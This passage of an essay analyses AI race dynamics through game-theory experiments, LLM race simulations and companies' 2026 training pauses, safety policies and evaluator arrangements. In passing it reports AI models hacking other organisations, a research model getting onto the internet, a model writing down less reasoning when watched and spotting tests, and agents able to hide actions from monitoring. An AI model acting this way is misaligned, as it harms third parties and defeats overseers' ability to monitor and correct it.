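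In Chicken, the payoffs were T = 80, R = 70, S = 50 and P = 40, with each point worth a 1 percent chance of winning a dollar. The table shows how often players held back after receiving each kind of information.

| Game | Partner promised to hold back | Partner promised to race | Partner had held back | Partner had raced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 50% | 16% | 60% | 21% |
| Stag Hunt | 98% | 13% | 83% | 56% |
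| Chicken | 62% | 30% | 60% | 58% |

The Stag Hunt results fit the theory well. Almost everyone who received a promise of restraint held back, and 92 percent of those who made the promise kept it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where racing always gives the higher payoff, players held back more often than the theory predicts. Many did so when they met someone who had held back before, even though they would not play that game with the same person again.

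In Chicken, a player who sees restraint and expects more of it should race. That expectation was reasonable here, because players whose partners had seen them hold back did so again 78 percent of the time. Against such a partner, racing earned about 71 points on average and holding back about 66. Yet 60 percent of players who had seen a partner hold back did so themselves, about the same as the 58 percent of those who had seen a partner race. Visible restraint did not make racing more common, and players overall held back 63 percent of the time when they could see each other's past actions, compared with 54 percent when they had no information. These figures imply that both players raced in about 15 percent of pairs with that information and 22.5 percent without it.

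People may have held back because their next partner might be watching and reward them for it. Habit was also important. Even in sessions without information, players who held back in one round did so again in the next 73 percent of the time.

Promises to race seemed to backfire. Players who believed such a promise should have held back, but only 30 percent of those who received one did, about half the rate among players who received a promise of restraint. With only four sessions, the difference was not statistically significant. The result is also weak evidence about binding commitments, such as a driver throwing away the steering wheel, because 57 percent of the players who promised to race then held back.

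The penalty when both players raced was also mild in this experiment. A player facing a racing partner lost only 10 points by racing too, the same amount they could gain by racing when their partner held back. In the running example of Chicken, the loss is seven times the gain. The players were also competing for only a dollar a round, against someone they would not meet again in that game, so executives competing for a whole industry may not pass up the chance to race ahead of a restrained rival as often.

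Two related experiments suggest that past behavior is a better guide than words, and that words do harm when they conflict with it. In a trust game, where an investor hands money to someone who may keep it, Bracht and Feltovich found much more cooperation when investors could see that person's previous decision. Messages had little effect. In *Words, Deeds and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich showed players both a partner's message and the partner's previous action. Outcomes improved when the two agreed and got worse when they conflicted. A developer that announces a pause while hiring for its next big training run may therefore do worse than one that says nothing.

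### People playing an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment designed with AI in mind. Pairs of people recruited online played companies in a technology race, and 340 of them completed it. In each round, both players simultaneously chose between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player won 50 if they were level. But a winner who had made unsafe moves could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of their moves that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

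The type of game depends on the maximum risk. If each player had to make only safe moves or only unsafe moves for the entire race, the rules would give these payoffs over an average race of nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Stag Hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Stag Hunt |

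The game is never Chicken at these risks. A loser keeps its earnings even if the winner suffers a disaster, so a player has no shared catastrophe to avoid by yielding. The players could also change their moves during the race, which made restraint harder to maintain than the table suggests. Against an opponent who always played safe, a player who made a single unsafe move in nine rounds would earn about 99 points on average even at the highest risk, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout.

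The players made unsafe moves 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The experimenters had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. Players who took more risks in a separate gambling task were no more likely to make unsafe moves.

This is a problem for the model on which the experiment was based. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy whichever strategy earns the most. With the same speed advantage, and a final prize far larger than the other earnings, everyone is better off if all play safe once the risk exceeds 33 percent, but safe strategies tend to spread only above 78 percent. Between these figures, developers race to their collective loss. The model therefore predicts very different behaviour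 at 60 and 90 percent, but people in the experiment did not behave very differently at those two levels.

Players responded more clearly to each other. The odds of a player making an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one, controlling for the player's own last move and position in the race. So people tended to match restraint with restraint, as in a Stag Hunt, instead of exploiting it. The experimenters found this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and each move depended on the whole history of the race, so the pattern does not prove that one player's restraint caused the other's.

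The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to make an unsafe move, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe move, the relationship seemed to disappear or reverse. The experiment gives only modest support to the fear that a developer will become more reckless if a rival gets ahead.

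Players in the experiment could not announce a pause, explain it or commit to it. They saw only each other's past moves and both sides' earnings, risk and progress. A safe move was costly but easy to reverse in the next round, so it resembled one of Osgood's small steps more than an unconditional pause.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a group that included both of the original experimenters repeated the race with language models as the players (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each racing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for human players.

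The models also differed in what they responded to. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. It barely helped predict GPT-5-nano's moves, which depended more on its position in the race. Claude Opus 5 raced on nearly every move when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is much closer to the best strategy under the game's payoffs than anything people did.

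These results are not good evidence of how AI companies would respond to a pause. Describing a company's executive as more or less willing to take risks changed the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, so a researcher could make a rival cautious or reckless by editing a sentence in the instructions. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. It was not one of the seven models, which may have understood more. As in the human experiment, the players chose in secret and could not communicate or make commitments.

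### Role-playing the race

Real developers can negotiate, make promises and spy on each other, and so can players in a simulation exercise. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024, and the findings come from structured interviews with the three people who led them.

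The facilitators recall that teams found it difficult to cooperate and usually managed it only when a government nationalized companies or formed partnerships with them. Even after agreeing to slow down and focus on safety, players found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Teams playing companies tended to stress safety to governments but often gave it low priority in private. Stealing model weights or technical secrets was one of the most common moves in the game. A rival that had learned from this would put little weight on an announced pause that it could not verify.

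Many sessions ended with several teams reaching extremely powerful AI at about the same time. When one side seemed about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong incentives to compete.

Intelligence Rising has no table of payoffs, so it cannot be matched to one of the four games. Broken agreements might come from a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt without trust, or Chicken. Players could make public agreements, and government control of a company could serve as a real commitment within the story. But the facilitators did not compare sessions in which someone paused with similar sessions in which nobody did, and they relied partly on memories several years old. The game's designers wanted to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI and built the game around a race,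 so some players may have raced because they thought the game was about racing.

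## What AI companies have bound themselves to, and how rivals responded

Nothing outside the game stopped the players in the experiments from changing their minds, whereas AI companies answer to creditors, shareholders and regulators. The companies have also published policies on when they would hold back, and some held back in 2026. They have spent and promised a great deal, but few of these steps remove a later option or make it harder to choose, so the companies have done little to bind themselves either to racing or to holding back.

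### Does the money force them to race?

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had committed to buy about $1.4 trillion of computing power over eight years. That month, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. A developer with such obligations looks like a driver in a game of chicken who has thrown away the steering wheel, because it would still owe the money if it stopped.

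But a developer that has to pay for chips under such a contract can use them to run its existing models for customers instead of training new ones, and there may be plenty of customers. OpenAI was considering a slowdown in September 2026 when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, because its new model, Astra, was using so much computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, calls this a "double-pause". A pause in training would have freed chips that OpenAI could have used immediately to serve customers.

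Chip contracts discourage a permanent stop to training much more than a short pause. Suppose a developer owes $100 billion a year for chips and uses half of them for training. A three-month pause frees $12.5 billion worth of capacity, and the developer loses $2.5 billion if it can sell 80 percent of that. If it stops for good, its models age and its customers leave. It then loses about $33 billion a year if a third of all its chips end up idle. The contracts are also a weak signal to rivals, who usually cannot see what it would cost to cancel them.

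Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, exposing the company to criticism from public investors. The offering raised a record $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the market valued the company at $2 trillion on the first day and around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. Shareholders who dislike a slowdown can sell, and a falling price would hurt managers and staff who own shares.

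But selling shares does not commit a company to race, and Anthropic used its prospectus to protect its freedom to slow down. It gave a general warning that safety measures could hold back its progress and, as Tech Trenches points out, disclosed that it had recently delayed training a new base model "for more than a month". Investors who bought shares after reading that can hardly claim that a pause deceived them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh a stated public purpose against profit.

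Eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced that the delay would last at least six weeks, which gave the new shareholders their first chance to object. The shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock because the index provider MSCI was adding it to its global indexes at that day's close. The prospectus had also already disclosed the delay. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors like pauses, but there was no sign that they punished this one. Impatient shareholders could in theory make a company's threat to resume racing believable, but so far Anthropic's do not seem impatient enough.

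Politicians have made vows too. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Aschenbrenner sees America's payoffs the same way, and a China with Chicken payoffs would have reason to yield if it believed Bessent. But Bessent attached no penalty to changing course, and he cannot bind Congress or a later president. His statement also left companies free to stop, as OpenAI did when it paused training later that month. His words matter to companies mainly because they make a law that would slow their rivals look less likely.

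### Promises with ways out

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. It lists the safeguards the company must have in place before it trains or releases more capable models, and early versions included a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

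The new condition limits what a rival can gain from a pause. Suppose Anthropic counts three months as a significant lead and stops when it is four months ahead. After a month, a rival working at full speed has cut the lead to three months, and Anthropic may start again. The rival has gained one month instead of four. To keep Anthropic stopped, the rival would have to stay behind or hide its progress.

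The condition also means that the policy requires the least of Anthropic when a race is closest, which is probably when competition adds the most danger. If two companies with rules like these are level, neither has a lead, so neither has to pause. This would happen often, because Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a different exception to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. As Rodriguez describes it, OpenAI might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Her summary leaves out that OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

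A rival with Chicken payoffs might treat this clause as a warning, since its own recklessness would make OpenAI less careful and a joint race more dangerous. But the clause can only loosen OpenAI's rules. If every rival paused, it would not require OpenAI to do anything in return. The least careful company could also lead several others to weaken their safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a competitor rated 20 releases a dangerous system, OpenAI may drop to 50. A third company with a similar clause can then cite both OpenAI and the original offender. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the competitor slows this decline, but the worst performer still sets the lower limit.

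In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure. It covers four developers that had not adopted Anthropic's evaluator promise, and because they all signed together, none had to go first. But the companies did not promise to slow down, and all six are American.

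California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act carry penalties and apply only to developers with annual revenues of $500 million or more. The legal affairs site Lawfare notes that this threshold shields smaller developers, although startups dispute that it spares them extra work. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes some promises legally binding for all the large companies at once, so a developer that complies is not holding back alone.

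However, each company writes its own framework and can revise it as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it. Companies have a reason to promise little, because each added promise is another one the state can find them breaking. Mowshowitz observes in thezvi that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and concludes that a company can submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

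The maximum fine for one violation is also small: $1 million, less than a millionth of Anthropic's market value at the end of November. If breaking a promise raised that value by 1 percent, the company would gain $13 billion, 13,000 times the fine. The law works mainly by exposing violations, so its effect depends on how much customers, courts and voters care about them.

Companies that voluntarily promise to accept outside scrutiny may still oppose laws that require it. In September, the New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts, Axios reports. A company might oppose a bill because it is badly written, or because it would prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. But opposing the bill also helps the company stay free to abandon its promise, which a law would prevent.

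### The pauses of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took five steps that outsiders might have read as holding back.

| Step | Stated reason | When outsiders learned of it | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training (August) | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's skill at hacking | 18 August | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses some training of unreleased models (summer) | Unauthorized actions by its own models | About 31 August | After several weeks |
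| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | A research model got onto the internet | Within days | 1 October, announced on 23 October |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Unauthorized behavior by the model | 28 September | Open-ended |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | A higher standard of security and alignment | 26 October, in its prospectus | January at the earliest |

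In each case the company itself decided when it was ready to continue, regardless of what rivals did, so these steps were neither conditional pauses nor permanent stops.

A short pause of this kind concedes little, even in Chicken. Suppose the developer stops for six weeks of a two-year contest and races for the rest. A rival that knows this should race during those six weeks and yield when the developer resumes. With the running example's payoffs, the rival then averages 1.12 points, compared with 1.06 if it holds back throughout. The difference would be larger if racing unopposed for six weeks could give the rival a lasting lead.

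Anthropic's pause came soon after OpenAI's but may not have been a response to it. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) calls Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal such a pause. Each company had recently discovered that its own models had broken into other organizations' systems. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and on 30 July Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 test runs had shown Claude hacking three organizations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at Meta, announced on 5 August, and at Google, which in September disclosed break-ins dating from May. When several companies make the same kind of mistake at about the same time, they may all become more cautious without influencing each other.

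Anthropic also did not tell the public about its summer pause for several weeks. While the pause was secret, it could not reassure or embolden rivals, so it could not have been a concession.

After its visible pause in August, OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began rolling out Astra on 3 September. According to Rodriguez, outside testers had told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe. The model recognized about half the time that it was in a test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Three days after the release began, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. A rival watching would have learned that OpenAI was worried but would go ahead before outsiders could determine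 whether the worry was justified.

OpenAI did not promptly disclose that it had resumed training after its September pause. The incident that triggered the pause happened on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, so training stopped for at most 11 days. During that time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. A rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have stayed paused for 22 days after OpenAI resumed.

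Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a different kind of restraint. A company that withholds a finished model gives up sales, but it may still learn from the model and use it for research. Early in September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased system more powerful than Astra had produced a proof for one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A company's products are therefore a poor guide to its progress, and a rival would be unwise to relax just because a product has not been released.

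Anthropic's November delay is the only one of the five that the company responsible did not link to a particular incident. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei denies that any safety or security incident caused it. Even if he is right about the immediate cause, the summer's break-ins may have influenced him, as he had described them in September as a reason for every company to act.

The delay came with the 14-day waiting period. In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) thinks this period could be enough to interrupt a runaway loop in which each model immediately starts building the next. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse. But it had released new versions of its top models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November, and was selling those while it delayed newer ones.

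Weeks before the announcement, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that doubles its speed but stops completely for six weeks of the year still makes about 77 percent more progress than before.

### What rivals did in the same weeks

Rivals kept releasing models throughout. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to stop training. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of uncertain reliability, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and while Anthropic was preparing its delay. If those dates are right, someone could cite them as evidence that restraint encourages rivals.

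Rivals' releases around the time of OpenAI's September pause prove very little about how they respond to restraint. OpenAI disclosed the pause only around 25 September, when Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was already out. Companies also plan, train and test a model for months before they release it, so Google must have begun work on its autumn models well before it could know what OpenAI or Anthropic would do that autumn.

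Releases had become so frequent that some were likely to fall during any pause by chance. At Google's rate of four new Gemini models in about five weeks, a random two-week period would contain at least one about 80 percent of the time. Even if a rival exploiting a pause were certain to release something, a release would be only 1.25 times as likely as if the rival were not exploiting it. An observer who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the rival was exploiting the pause should raise that estimate to only about 56 percent after seeing a release.

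If a rival sped up because another company slowed down, the change would show up first in decisions that outsiders rarely see, such as when the rival begins a training run, how many chips it assigns, or whether it shortens a safety test. Even an analyst who could see these decisions would want to compare those weeks with similar ones in which nobody paused, and no such comparison exists. The five steps fell within about five months, amid the same break-ins and public alarm, and Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares.

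The order of events would equally fit the opposite theory, that one company's restraint encourages another's. By 26 October, four weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic had decided to delay its next model. Perhaps OpenAI's restraint reassured Anthropic, as in a Stag Hunt, or made waiting less of a competitive disadvantage, since a strong competing product would no longer appear in October. Amodei attributes the delay to neither, saying that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

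Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting in September, though Siddiqui notes that agreement might be hard to reach. The two companies were still making separate proposals on 30 November. A few hours after Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, but did not offer a matching delay. They wrote that OpenAI's September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that a company which slows down without shared standards cannot know whether others are doing the same.

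OpenAI proposed that the leading labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that each show it has adequate safeguards before crossing the next threshold. It would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's essay names no one to verify compliance and sets no penalty for violations. OpenAI promised to publish its own perplexity figures, although they are commercially sensitive. But Pachocki admits that they are hard to compare between labs, and outsiders cannot check them because they come from internal code. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick, but he wants the limits set by law rather than by the agreement among labs that OpenAI proposed.

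OpenAI did not match Anthropic's delay and, as far as outsiders can tell, did not speed up either. Smaller companies were more hostile. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, complained that Amodei's proposed law would let established companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. A competitor that suspects this motive will not take a leader's pause as evidence of danger. Le Pogam also asked who would watch the officials with the power to shut down AI development.

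The American government responded to the summer's events with the accord on auditing and an arrangement with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Neither limits how fast a company may develop AI. A developer that stopped in the hope of prompting a binding speed limit had not yet got one, though lawmakers would have had little time to pass it.

### A promise that rivals matched

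In September, Amodei made a promise about outside evaluators on Anthropic's behalf without waiting for other companies to agree, and OpenAI soon followed with a similar one. Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October, but UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described OpenAI's version as something the company had promised to introduce.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material, or the design of the models. Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

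Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will see more than SecureBio and can publish without approval.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* recounts a Reuters report from that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant power over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations. The companies still choose their own evaluators, so they might not invite a difficult one back. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators who want to be invited back still have a reason to avoid displeasing it.

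Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but thinks it has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies turned out to have too much intellectual property to protect. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its speed counts in the arrangement's favor, because a company urging everyone to slow down had little to gain from such a finding.

OpenAI has also let outsiders review its internal systems. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published the results of a pilot review in October. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, which a team with lasting access could do.

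Matching this promise is also much easier than matching a pause. CNA notes that companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. A rival that admits them gives up some secrecy and gains some trust, but it can keep training at full speed. OpenAI's promise therefore shows that one company's example can spread when rivals give up little by copying it, but it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would have copied a six-week delay.

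Evaluators could make it easier for rivals to match a future delay. METR's team may be able to see the training dates that Tech Trenches complains outsiders cannot check. If OpenAI admitted a similar team, neither company would have to wait three weeks for an announcement that the other had started again.
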